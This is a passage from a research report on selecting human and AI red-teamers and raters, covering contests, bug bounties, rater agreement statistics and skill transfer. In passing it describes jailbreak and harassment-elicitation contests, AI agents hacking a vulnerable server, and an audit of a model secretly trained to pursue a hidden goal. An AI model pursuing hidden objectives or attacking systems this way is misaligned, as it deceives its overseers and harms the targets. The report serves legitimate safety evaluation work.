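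This is close to the trial an employer would want, with a cheap qualifying round followed by new targets. Kennedy and colleagues don't report whether the people with the best qualifying scores also did best at the conference. That comparison might have shown little, because the team had at most 30 people, all with high qualifying scores.

The prize rules also affect who comes top. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a 2025 contest for attacking AI agents that offered $171,800 for total successes, speed and being first to break a model, among other achievements. People with more free time have an advantage in total successes, while starting early helps people win the prizes for first breaks. These incentives make sense for collecting attacks, but employers recruiting from the leaderboard should check which prize each person won.

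Paying red-teamers for new ideas, as a way to discourage copying, can backfire. *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025), an unfinished draft, reports two experiments in which online workers each had three chats with a model and tried to make it produce harassment. Some earned a bonus based on how harassing the replies were. For others, the bonus also depended on how different the replies were from earlier ones. The second group wrote more varied messages but were worse at producing harassment, and their combined score for harm and novelty was lower in both experiments.

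Many replies in these experiments scored close to zero, and asking for novelty made this worse, so a trial with this rule might separate candidates poorly. Among replies above a minimum level of harm, Rehse and colleagues found that people paid for novelty produced more novel ones. An employer could therefore let candidates concentrate on breaking the model, then count the different ideas among their successes. The draft concludes that recruiting skilled red-teamers is essential, but its section comparing strong and weak performers is still blank.

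In a contest at the DEF CON hacking convention in 2024, participants looked for flaws that a language model's published description didn't mention. The winner of the prize for best single submission showed that the model readily gave legal advice and made up laws. Writing for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they credited their success to understanding what the organisers meant by a flaw, knowing what language models can do, and sensing which failures could hurt people.

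The account is persuasive, but it comes from one winner, and people who lost may have had the same strengths. The winner also benefited from help. They didn't understand the difference between a one-off vulnerability and a broader flaw until an organiser explained it, and the judges told them that their first eight examples were promising but that they needed 20. An equally skilled person who was too shy to ask might have won nothing. Employers should therefore standardise the feedback in a trial as well as the instructions.

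A success count also leaves out how much a flaw matters. The winning entry's 20 examples all demonstrated the same flaw, so it would have scored only one point in a count of different ideas. The judges valued it because it showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses.

### Bug bounties

Software companies have paid outsiders to find security bugs for much longer than AI companies have run red-teaming contests, and the results are even more uneven. On one platform, the median hacker had reported ten vulnerabilities and the most productive more than 23,000, according to *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018). The top hacker's reports were all of one common type, so automated scanning probably explains much of the total. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023) cites several earlier studies in which only a small fraction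 of hunters found a substantial number of bugs.

AI red-teaming records are worse than contest data for judging skill because they list what people found but not how long they looked. Someone with two bugs may have spent a weekend or a year on them. Most people also find too few bugs to be ranked. Wang, Banchio and colleagues studied 957 bugs that 487 researchers reported to Google over two years, an average of about two each (*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, 2025).

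Google's records show how much results depend on who takes part. In July 2024 the company raised its top rewards by up to 200 percent. The number of new researchers didn't rise, but a few highly productive ones joined, and experienced participants shifted their attention to more valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues can't rule out other causes, though they found no comparable change in competing programmes. A company may therefore gain more by raising pay to attract better people than by running a longer trial. The experienced participants' results also changed with no obvious change in their skill, so employers need to know what each candidate was paid to look for before comparing bounty records.

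### Backgrounds

Many organisers recruit people from varied backgrounds because they expect them to find different problems. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that people's backgrounds may influence their strategies and the risks they uncover. The evidence that background makes someone more successful is weaker.

*STAR* (2024) compared attacks by red-teamers who belonged to the demographic group the attack concerned with attacks by people who didn't. Members got the model to break some rule in 41 percent of cases, and non-members in 35 percent. Members got it to break the specific rule they had been asked to target in 26 percent of cases, and non-members in 29 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results give an employer who wants a high success rate no reason to prefer members. But success rates don't show whether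 the two groups found different failures, and finding different failures is the main reason to recruit a varied team.

Ganguli and colleagues couldn't examine this either, because they collected the attacks anonymously and couldn't connect them to workers' answers in a demographic survey. Deng and colleagues gave an automated attacker invented personas, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. In some versions, this raised its success rate without making its attacks less varied. But an AI model's idea of a yoga instructor is weak evidence about real ones, so the result supports varying an automated attacker's instructions more than it supports choosing people by occupation.

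### Teams in blind audits

In a blind audit, the organiser plants a problem in a model and asks people who don't know what it is to find it. This gives the test a clear right answer, as planted vulnerabilities do in code review. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four teams. Three found the goal. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internal workings and training data.

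The difference in access is the obvious explanation, so the result is almost no evidence of which team was most skilled. It is even weaker evidence of any individual's skill, since one person may have had the key idea in each successful team. An employer could learn more by planting different problems in several models and changing the teams each time, so that each person works with many others.

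Identifying skilled people through blind audits would be slow, because each audit gives only one result. Even if people worked alone, it would take about 12 audits each to distinguish someone who finds the problem 75 percent of the time from someone who finds it 25 percent of the time. At two days per audit, that is nearly five working weeks per person. Giving partial credit for useful evidence would shorten this. For now, blind audits seem better for comparing methods and levels of access than for choosing staff.

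### AI systems as red-teamers

AI attackers can take much longer trials than people. An organiser can restart the same model hundreds of times, run copies side by side and erase its memory between attempts, so unlike a person, it doesn't tire or learn from earlier attempts.

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four older models each try 100 times to break into all three services on the same deliberately insecure server. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model qwen2.5-coder in 25. The 400 runs took about 60 hours in total.

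Earlier studies typically used one to ten runs per model, which can easily give the wrong impression. With one run each, there would be only a 42 percent chance that GPT-4o-mini succeeded while qwen2.5-coder failed. The reverse would happen 11 percent of the time, and otherwise they would tie. With 100 runs each, there is little doubt that GPT-4o-mini was better at this task.

More runs would not have corrected the faults in this test, however. Service outages at Anthropic ended 39 of Claude's runs early, and it fell short only in those runs. Without the outages it might well have come first. Erdem had also left Claude on a setting that made its output more random, and three of the models had access to only their most recent exchanges, while qwen2.5-coder had access to all of its exchanges. All the runs used one server, so they measure success against that server far better than hacking ability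 in general.

Gemini, the most successful model, used 48 different sequences of steps in its 100 runs, while GPT-4o-mini, which succeeded less often, used 98. A developer testing whether one system is vulnerable would choose Gemini, but one looking for unexpected weaknesses might learn more from GPT-4o-mini.

General capability is a good first guide to which AI models will be strong attackers. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the safety training from 22 models and had them attack other models in more than 600 pairings. Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their scores on a broad academic test (rank correlation above 0.84). Scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy predicted success better than scores in science and engineering.

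General ability tests predict people's job performance much less well, with a correlation of about 0.31 in the hiring research. The AI attackers ranged from tiny models to large ones, and this wider spread of ability probably explains much of the gap. An organiser would still need an attack trial to find the best of several leading models with similar test scores.

Panfilov and colleagues also found that attacks mostly fail once the target is more capable than the attacker. They forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. The injection contest supports the forecast only weakly. More capable models were slightly harder to break, but the link wasn't statistically significant, and the developer's training seemed to matter more. If the forecast is right, trials of human red-teamers will also have to get longer. Telling Ana and Ben apart would take about 760 attempts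 each instead of 370 if their success rates fell from 6 and 2 percent to 3 and 1 percent.

People still do better than language models on some tasks. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models reworded statements to fool a classifier meant to tell true statements from false ones. The classifier's accuracy score, on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, fell to 0.59 when people did the rewording and to 0.77 when language models did. People took 46 percent more attempts to have their greatest effect, so a strict limit on attempts would have understated their advantage.

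Many candidates will combine the two by writing software to attack for them. On Crucible, people who used automation solved 69.5 percent of the puzzles they tried, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked by hand. The gap may overstate how much automation helps, because people who can write such software may be better at the puzzles anyway. Mulla and colleagues also automatically classed any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the automated group includes some of the most persistent users by definition. When people working by hand succeeded, they were often about five times as fast as those who used automation.

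Before a trial of human candidates, an organiser can also run several AI attackers a few hundred times against each possible target to get a rough measure of its difficulty. Some puzzles on Crucible suited people better than software, so a small human pilot is still worthwhile.

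## Finding good raters when the right answer is uncertain

A developer can check an attack by running it again, but a rater still has to decide whether the model's reply was harmful enough to count. Raters are harder to test than attackers because there is often no agreed answer to compare their ratings with.

Ganguli and colleagues ran into this problem when they reviewed 1,000 of the attacks on their AI assistant. Three reviewers rated each attack's success from 0 to 4, the same scale the crowdworker who made the attack had used. Agreement among the four, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and anything lower as failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

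### What kappa measures

Two raters who are only guessing will still agree on some items, so kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss's version averages over all pairs when there are more than two raters. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Suppose two reviewers each call 35 percent of attacks successful, about the share that the crowdworkers reported. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or about 55 percent, of attacks. A kappa of 0.55 then means that they agree on about 80 percent.

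Fleiss's kappa counts ratings of 3 and 4 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 0 and 4. The yes-or-no version ignores most of the small differences, so the rise from 0.32 to 0.49 doesn't show that people judge better when they answer yes or no.

Kappa can also be low when raters nearly always agree. In *WHBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about women's health, two AI judges gave the same verdict on equity 91.7 percent of the time, yet their kappa was 0.15. The kappa formula implies that they would have agreed about 90 percent of the time by chance, which happens when almost every answer gets the same verdict. The judges agreed less often on whether answers followed instructions, 85.7 percent of the time, but their kappa was 0.64. An employer who compares raters by kappa should therefore give them all the same items, including a fair number of both harmful and harmless ones.

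Agreement also depends heavily on what raters are asked to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians had an average kappa of about 0.61 when they judged whether AI models had answered clinical questions correctly. When they judged how difficult the questions were, their agreement was only 0.21 on a similar measure.

### Hidden questions with known answers

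The most direct test of a rater is to slip some items with known answers into their work and count how many they get right. The standard error of the result is:

standard error = √[accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of items]

If a rater gets 80 percent of 25 items right, the standard error is 8 percentage points, so the rater's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 96 percent. With 100 items, the standard error is 4 points. Telling a rater who is right 80 percent of the time from one who is right 70 percent takes about 290 items each, by the formula used earlier for Ana's and Ben's attacks.

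Candidates are easier to sort when their accuracy varies more. If their true accuracies average 80 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a 25-item test has a reliability of 0.63, and a 60-item test reaches 0.80.

Getting good labels takes far fewer known-answer items than choosing people does. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied how many known-answer items to give workers who estimate quantities such as prices. If an employer corrects each worker's bias using only those items, the best number is roughly the square root of all the items the worker answers, or about ten out of 100. It rises to about 15 if workers also differ in how erratic they are. If the employer estimates the workers' biases and the unknown answers together, about three may be enough in a job with 1,000 items. But ten items would leave a standard error of nearly 13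 points on the accuracy of our 80 percent rater, far too much for a hiring decision.

Detecting bias still requires some known answers. If every rater scores harm one point too low, their scores look exactly as they would if the replies were one point less harmful.

Finding suitable known-answer items is often the hardest part. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that employers tend to use crowdworkers where the truth is hard to establish, and that workers notice and flag known-answer items that come from a small, repeated pool. For AI output, an employer could use tasks that it can check in a way the rater can't. For example, it could run two programs and ask the rater which one works, or plant errors in a summary for the rater to find. Such items measure skill at spotting checkable faults, which may not carry over to judging whether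 advice is wise.

### Qualifying tests

Qualifying tests check raters against known answers before the work starts, usually on very few items. *SafeTutors* (2026), a project on the safety of AI tutors, used ten-item tests with a pass mark of eight, and 24 of 33 crowdworkers passed. A rater with a true accuracy of 80 percent fails a test like this about one time in three, while one with a true accuracy of 70 percent passes 38 percent of the time. People who guess on yes-or-no items pass only about 5 percent of the time, so the test is much better at excluding guessers than at separating adequate raters from good ones.

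Retakes weaken a qualification test further. *MENLO* (2025), which studied how natural AI writing sounds in 47 languages, required raters to match 80 percent of the researchers' own labels and retrained those who fell short. Training may well help, but on a ten-item test with the same pass mark, someone who stays at 70 percent accuracy has a 62 percent chance of passing at least once in two tries.

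Making the test harder doesn't necessarily select better raters. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) used a test to screen people for labeling the emotions in recorded speech. Only 40 percent of candidates passed the first version, yet it seemed to filter them poorly. Adding three questions that compared two recordings cut the pass rate to 23.5 percent but improved the quality of the labels little, so the researchers dropped those questions.

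Continuous checks can catch people who pass and then stop trying. *EmoBench-UA* (2025), a Ukrainian emotion dataset, mixed known-answer items into the work and suspended anyone whose accuracy on recent ones fell below 40 percent. It also permanently banned people who submitted three pages in a row in under 15 seconds each. These rules are sensible for removing careless workers, but they wouldn't catch a mediocre rater who tries hard.

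### Agreement with an expert

When there is no answer key, an employer can compare candidates' judgments with those of someone it trusts. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early series of language models trained on people's preferences. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked AI outputs, and the researchers measured how often the candidates' labels matched their own. The researchers also marked candidates' replies to delicate requests out of 7 and asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise. They looked for about 75 percent agreement on the flagging and ranking tasks and a mark of 6 on the replies, but made the final choice subjectively.

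The screened labellers later agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, while a separate, unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed 77.3 percent of the time. This is at most weak evidence against the screening. OpenAI wanted people who notice sensitive content, and such people may disagree more because they notice different things. Agreement also doesn't show which group was more often right.

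An expert who makes mistakes can cause an employer to reject good raters. If a rater is right with probability p and the expert with probability q on yes-or-no items, and their errors are independent, then:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose the expert is right 80 percent of the time. A rater who is right 90 percent of the time will agree with the expert on only 74 percent of items, and so will miss a 75 percent cut-off despite being more accurate than the expert.

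Pooling several experts' ratings gives a better answer key. In *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026), four experts rated how helpful 24 school counselling sessions were. A single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.53, and the average of all four had a reliability of 0.82, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. An employer needs to pay for the experts' ratings only once, since every candidate can then rate the same items.

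Researchers sometimes keep only the items on which all the experts agreed, which gives a cleaner answer key but leaves out many of the difficult items. In the three sets of human ratings examined in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), raters reached only partial consensus on 29 to 60 percent of items and low consensus on another 3 to 50 percent.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

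Raters can also be compared with one another. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and it estimates the raters' accuracy and the right answers together. Ipeirotis (2011) sets it out in four steps:

1. Take the majority's answer to each item as the right one.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they gave that answer.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to accurate raters.
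4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each judge whether 100 replies are harmful. All three agree on 44 of them. Ana is the odd one out on 12, Ben on 14 and Carla on 30. For simplicity, assume that half the replies are harmful and that each rater is equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones.

| Estimated accuracy | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
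| From the majority's answers | 88% | 86% | 70% |
| After one repeat | 86% | 84% | 63% |
| When the numbers settle | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Scoring against the majority vote overstated Carla's accuracy, because her own vote helped decide what counted as right. In step 3, each vote multiplies the odds that its answer is right by the rater's accuracy divided by their error rate. This ratio ends up as 9 for Ana, 4 for Ben and 1.5 for Carla. When Ana disagrees with both others, her vote outweighs their two, because the odds that she is right are 9 to 4 × 1.5, or 3 to 2.

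It may seem suspicious that anyone can measure accuracy without knowing a single answer, but with three raters the arithmetic is short. If errors are independent, the agreement formula above can be rewritten as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

Ana and Ben agree on 74 replies, Ana and Carla on 58, and Ben and Carla on 56, so the left-hand side is 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, respectively. Multiplying the two values that involve Ana and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of Ana's (2p − 1), so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 0.9. The other root would make Ana wrong 90 percent of the time, which the method rules out by assuming that most raters do better than chance.

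The full model gives each rater a separate error rate for each type of item, which helps expose lazy raters. Ipeirotis describes a worker who sorted websites and marked nearly everything G, getting 99.9 percent of the G sites right but only 0.8 percent of the X sites. If nine sites in ten were G, this worker would have been right 90 percent of the time without providing any useful information.

The method's weak point is its assumption that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose Ana is right 90 percent of the time, while Ben and Carla are right 70 percent of the time and always give the same answer because they rely on the same shortcut. The method would estimate that Ben and Carla are never wrong and that Ana is right only 66 percent of the time. An employer who trusted these figures would reject the best rater, and adding more items wouldn't help. A few items with known answers would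 reveal the mistake, but they should be difficult, since everyone gets the easy ones right.

### Whether screening predicts later quality

Few researchers have followed screened raters into later work. Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) did so in *A Needle in a Haystack*, starting with 200 MTurk workers who had approval rates of at least 99 percent. The workers judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria, and one item checked whether they were reading the instructions. Sixty-two failed that check, and only 26 passed the screening with at most one mistake. Those 26 could then do about an hour of further rating, and 12 finished it.

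Eight of the 12 completed a new, longer rating task. Their agreement, by a measure similar to kappa, was 0.53, compared with 0.08 among 276 unscreened workers. The unscreened workers had less practice because they rated only about two items each, but counting only those who took enough time and rated at least three items hardly changed the result. The screening cost about $43 per person who passed, which is cheap for such a large improvement.

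It is much less clear that the screened workers were right. On 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores (95 percent interval −0.61 to 0.65), so they could be anything from useless raters to quite good ones. The study provides good evidence that an hour of screening removes people who don't read the text, but almost none that it finds people with good judgment.

Raters also don't always agree with themselves. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a study in which 33 graduate students judged the same AI responses twice, first by scoring each response and then by choosing between two. The kappa between a student's choices and those implied by the same student's scores was 0.50, not much higher than the 0.38 to 0.40 between different students. Few responses caused strong disagreement in both formats.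 A candidate who scores single responses well may therefore do less well at comparing pairs, so the trial should use the same format as the job.

### Judges of AI debates

Some raters will have to judge answers on subjects they don't understand. One proposal is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this and related set-ups on 507 people, using questions about obscure technologies. In the basic version, people chose the right answer 41 percent of the time before reading the debate and 58 percent afterwards. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve.

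People judged more accurately when they were more confident. Across the debate experiments, 61 percent of people's judgments after the debate were right, compared with 74 percent of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. But each person judged only one debate, so the results can't show whether some people are consistently better judges than others. An employer would need to have each candidate judge dozens of debates to find out.

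UK AISI asks in its research agenda whether developers could improve alignment by weighting raters' judgments by confidence. Developers could give less weight to a rater's unsure choices, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In a result relevant to the first option, Carro and colleagues found that groups that weighted votes by confidence reached 65 percent accuracy after the debate, compared with 63 percent for plain voting. However, weighted voting was ahead by the same margin before the debate, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

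Weighting raters by their calibration is harder because somebody has to measure it first. A perfectly calibrated rater who is 80 percent confident in each of 25 judgments could easily get anywhere from 16 to 24 right, because the standard error of the score is 8 percentage points. A short test therefore can't distinguish mild overconfidence from bad luck. Calibration also depends on the set-up. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges' Brier scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after they heard from a single adviser. An employer using such weights should measure raters' calibration on the kind of task they will do, and start with weights that differ only a little.

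### AI models as raters

AI raters sometimes agree with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two human experts scored conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64, and an AI rater's agreement with them was similar.

Agreement between AI raters is much weaker evidence, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the correction used earlier for batches of similar attacks, the nine votes counted for about as much as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or 2.2, independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent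 of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9 percent of items. Dawid and Skene's method and weighting by accuracy closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Some of the errors may be defensible readings that most people didn't share, but the models' agreement would still mislead an employer who wants to predict people's judgments.

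*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate their shared errors. AI judges in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares AI-written literature reviews, agreed with each other even on criteria where they diverged from experts, possibly because they all favour fluent, well-formatted text. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two leading models had a kappa of 0.60 when they labelled whether later research had answered a question, while two human raters had a kappa of 0.17. Checking only the models against each other would have made the labels seem far more reliable than they were.

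AI judges also differ in strictness. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three of them checked the same 300 solutions to science problems for illegitimate shortcuts. Claude and Gemini each flagged about 26 percent, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46 percent. The judges tended to miss shortcuts in problems they couldn't have solved themselves. A test for AI raters therefore needs items as hard as the work they will judge, with answers that come from people or direct checks.

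### Error or viewpoint

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gives strong reasons to doubt that disagreement between raters is error, as this report has so far assumed. Three certified psychiatrists used the same scoring guide to rate 360 AI responses to mental health messages. Inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across eight criteria. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes would do the most damage. Their average scores on a five-point scale differed by as much as 1.69 points.

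Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third paid more attention to culture. If an employer chose raters for their agreement with the first psychiatrist, the team's reliability would look excellent, but its members would share one clinical philosophy and nobody would notice what it overlooks. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) likewise treats experts' disagreement as something to study rather than an error to remove, and cites earlier findings that majority votes can erase real differences between raters.

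Employers can answer much of this objection by measuring accuracy and viewpoint separately. Liu and colleagues' model already does so in a simple way:

score = true value of the item + rater's bias + random error

If Carla scores every reply one point lower than Ana does, the employer can correct for her strictness by adding a point. A rater whose scores vary at random is much less useful, even if they are right on average. More elaborate models allow for groups of people who want different things. Dsouza and Kovatchev cite Poddar and colleagues, who modelled such groups separately and did 10 to 25 percent better than existing methods.

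Telling a minority view from a consistent mistake still requires some questions with clear answers, because both produce the same pattern of disagreement. A rater who misses a wrong drug dose in a reply has made a factual error, but a rater's view on whether the reply should have urged the person to call a crisis line may depend on their philosophy. An employer could select people on the factual questions, then use the others to choose accurate raters who don't all think alike. No test of raters can settle which philosophy the AI system should follow, so the developer has to decide that openly instead of leaving it to whoever passed the screening.

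## Whether the skill carries over to other domains

A testing institute knows that Ana is very good at getting past image filters. It now needs someone to find security holes in an AI coding agent, and could either assign Ana or run a new trial. Psychologists disagree about whether her skill would carry over. Some think a general ability underlies judgment tasks, so people who do well on one tend to do well on others. Others think expertise consists mostly of specific knowledge, so Ana may be no better with code than anyone else.

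Both positions have good evidence, partly because they rest on different comparisons. Fingerprint examiners beat everyone else at comparing fingerprints, which shows that knowledge matters. But it doesn't show whether the best examiner would also be the best of the group at something new, and an employer needs to know the equivalent about Ana.

### The case for a general ability

Superforecasters maintained high accuracy over hundreds of questions on many topics, according to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*. They came from fields such as law, pharmacy and photography, and no one could have mastered all the topics, so subject knowledge can't explain their success. However, for every question they did the same kind of work, reading the news, estimating a probability and updating it. This is strong evidence that skill carries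 over between subjects, but weaker evidence that it does so between tasks.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, compared superforecasters with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates on tasks other than forecasting, using two online surveys of about 340 people each. Participants put numbers on phrases such as "likely" in mock intelligence reports, chose between medical tests and solved probability problems. Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every type of task. In one problem, 10 in every 1,000 engine parts have a crack. A scanner catches nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 10 of the 990 sound parts, so a flagged part has a 9 in 19, or 47 percent, chance of being cracked. Forty-six percent of superforecasters got this right, compared with 19 percent of ordinary forecasters and 6 percent of undergraduates.

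Education and training could explain part of the superforecasters' lead. About two-thirds of them had a postgraduate degree, while none of the undergraduates had finished a first degree. The ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability. Superforecasters who got a probability problem wrong missed by about as much as other people who got it wrong. This suggests that more superforecasters knew the rule, not that they had a better general feel for probability.

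The correlations between individuals' scores on different types of task were low, from 0.08 to 0.39, with an average of 0.20. A combined score from all the tasks had correlations of 0.46 and 0.60 with being a superforecaster in the two surveys, or 0.73 and 0.84 after a correction for unreliability. These higher correlations come from comparing an elite group with everyone else, so the 0.20 average is more relevant to an employer who wants to predict one person's score on a new task from their score on a single old one. That average is probably too low, because some of the tasks consisted of only one or two questions.

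Research on visual inspection gives stronger support. Researchers asked people to remember, match and judge six categories of computer-generated objects (Medical Xpress, 2022). A general ability for recognising objects explained over 89 percent of the differences between people across these tasks and categories.

Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *Match me if you can*, gave 248 untrained people pairs of images and asked whether both came from the same source. The images showed faces, fingerprints, fired cartridge cases, and prints stamped with carved potatoes. People who did well with one kind of image tended to do well with the others. One shared component explained 42 percent of the variation in the first experiment and 35 percent in the second.

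Those figures describe raw scores, which include luck, while the much higher 89 percent comes from a model that separates out much of the luck. They also need converting to show how strongly the tasks correlate. The first experiment had five measures, the four matching tasks and a motivation questionnaire unrelated to them. If the matching tasks all have a correlation of r with one another, their shared component makes up (1 + 3r) / 5 of the total. Setting this to 0.42 gives an r of about 0.37, and the second experiment, with six measures, gives nearly the same. A correlation of that size is useful for predicting who will do well, but it is far from complete transfer.

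The ability was also narrower than the word "general" suggests. In the second experiment, people searched for an object among 16 others, and their speed was mostly unrelated to their skill at matching, although both tasks involve looking carefully at pictures. Familiarity also matters. Earlier research cited in *Individual differences in perceptual abilities in medical imaging* found that skill with one type of unfamiliar object explained 23 percent of the variation in skill with another (a correlation of about 0.48), but only 10 percent for faces or cars (about 0.32).

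Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2026) found in *Domain-General Object Recognition Predicts Human Ability to Tell Real From AI-Generated Faces* that people who are good at recognising objects in general are also better at spotting AI-generated faces. Intelligence, experience with AI and skill at recognising faces did not predict who would do well, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Some People Are Naturally Better at Detecting AI Images*. A short object-recognition test might therefore help an employer choose raters to check images. It seems much less likely to identify people who can find a gap in a company's safety argument.

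### The case for particular knowledge

Expert radiologists do better than novices on medical images, but the review *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* concludes that their visual expertise is specific to medicine, much as chess players' expertise is specific to chess. Other skills can be even narrower. Studies cited in *Jack of all trades, master of one* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2024) found that orthodontists judge the symmetry of faces better than novices but not that of other objects, and that experts on modern cars have no advantage with antique ones. Case specificity in medicine and task-specific knowledge in auditing are further evidence that expertise can be narrow.

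Growns and colleagues then tested 85 forensic examiners, who specialised in faces, fingerprints or firearms, and 93 novices. Everyone did the same four matching tasks, one for each specialty and one with unfamiliar prints. The table shows average sensitivity, which measures how well people tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. Guessing gives a score of 0, and higher scores are better.

| Images | Novices | Examiners from the other two fields | Specialists |
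|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.19 |
| Fingerprints | 0.38 | 1.60 | 2.91 |
| Cartridge cases | 2.31 | 3.16 | 3.39 |

Specialists did best in their own field each time. Examiners from other fields also beat novices, with about half of the specialists' advantage on faces and fingerprints and nearly four-fifths of it on cartridge cases. Examiners also beat novices on the unfamiliar prints. They may have learned a method of comparison that works on any image, or people who are already good at comparing images may be more likely to enter the profession.

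For individual examiners, by contrast, scores in their own field had a correlation of −0.09 with their scores in the other fields. This figure is hard to take at face value, for reasons that affect most studies of skilled people. Read literally, it would mean that an employer could learn nothing about a fingerprint examiner's skill with faces from their skill with fingerprints.

### What can hide or exaggerate transfer

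Suppose an institute gives the same people one short trial on image filters and another on code security, and their scores have a correlation of 0.30. This looks like weak transfer. But if each trial has a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation in each set of scores is luck, and people who are lucky in one trial are no more likely to be lucky in the other. The standard correction is:

correlation between skills = observed correlation / √(reliability of first trial × reliability of second trial)

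Correcting the observed correlation of 0.30 for the two trials' reliabilities of 0.5 gives 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.60, which is substantial. Even if the two trials measured exactly the same skill, the observed correlation would only reach 0.50.

The correction also magnifies error in the observed figure. With 50 people, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.02 to 0.53. The correction doubles both ends, giving a range from about 0.05 to more than 1, so the skills could be almost unrelated or identical. With 200 people, the corrected interval is still wide, from 0.34 to 0.84.

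The corrected correlation depends heavily on which reliability goes into the formula. In the California science assessment, the reliability of a single task was 0.84 between judges but only 0.32 across tasks. If two one-task trials with these reliabilities had an observed correlation of 0.30, the corrected correlation would be 0.36 using the reliability between judges and 0.94 using the reliability across tasks. The reliability across tasks is the right one to use, because most of the luck comes from which task a person happens to get.

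A corrected correlation also estimates how well trial scores would predict skill if luck didn't affect them. The institute has only Ana's actual score, and luck accounts for half the variance in such scores, so their correlation with skill in code security is 0.60 × √0.5, or about 0.42.

Testing only skilled people also makes transfer harder to detect, just as hiring only high scorers makes a good trial look less predictive. Suppose the correlation between the two skills is 0.60 among all applicants, and the institute tests only those who are truly in the top tenth at image filters. Within this group, the correlation between the skills drops to 0.29. Luck accounts for most of the differences in their image-filter scores, and if the trials are the same as before, the observed correlation is only about 0.07. A researcher would need around 1,500 people to detect a correlation that small reliably,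 and one who tested 50 would probably conclude that the skills were unrelated.

Mellers and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found such weak links between different kinds of good judgment because their participants mostly had similar skill. That explanation is reasonable, but a study that compares superforecasters with undergraduates has the opposite problem. Its participants vary more in skill than the candidates on any employer's shortlist, so its correlations will be higher than the employer should expect.

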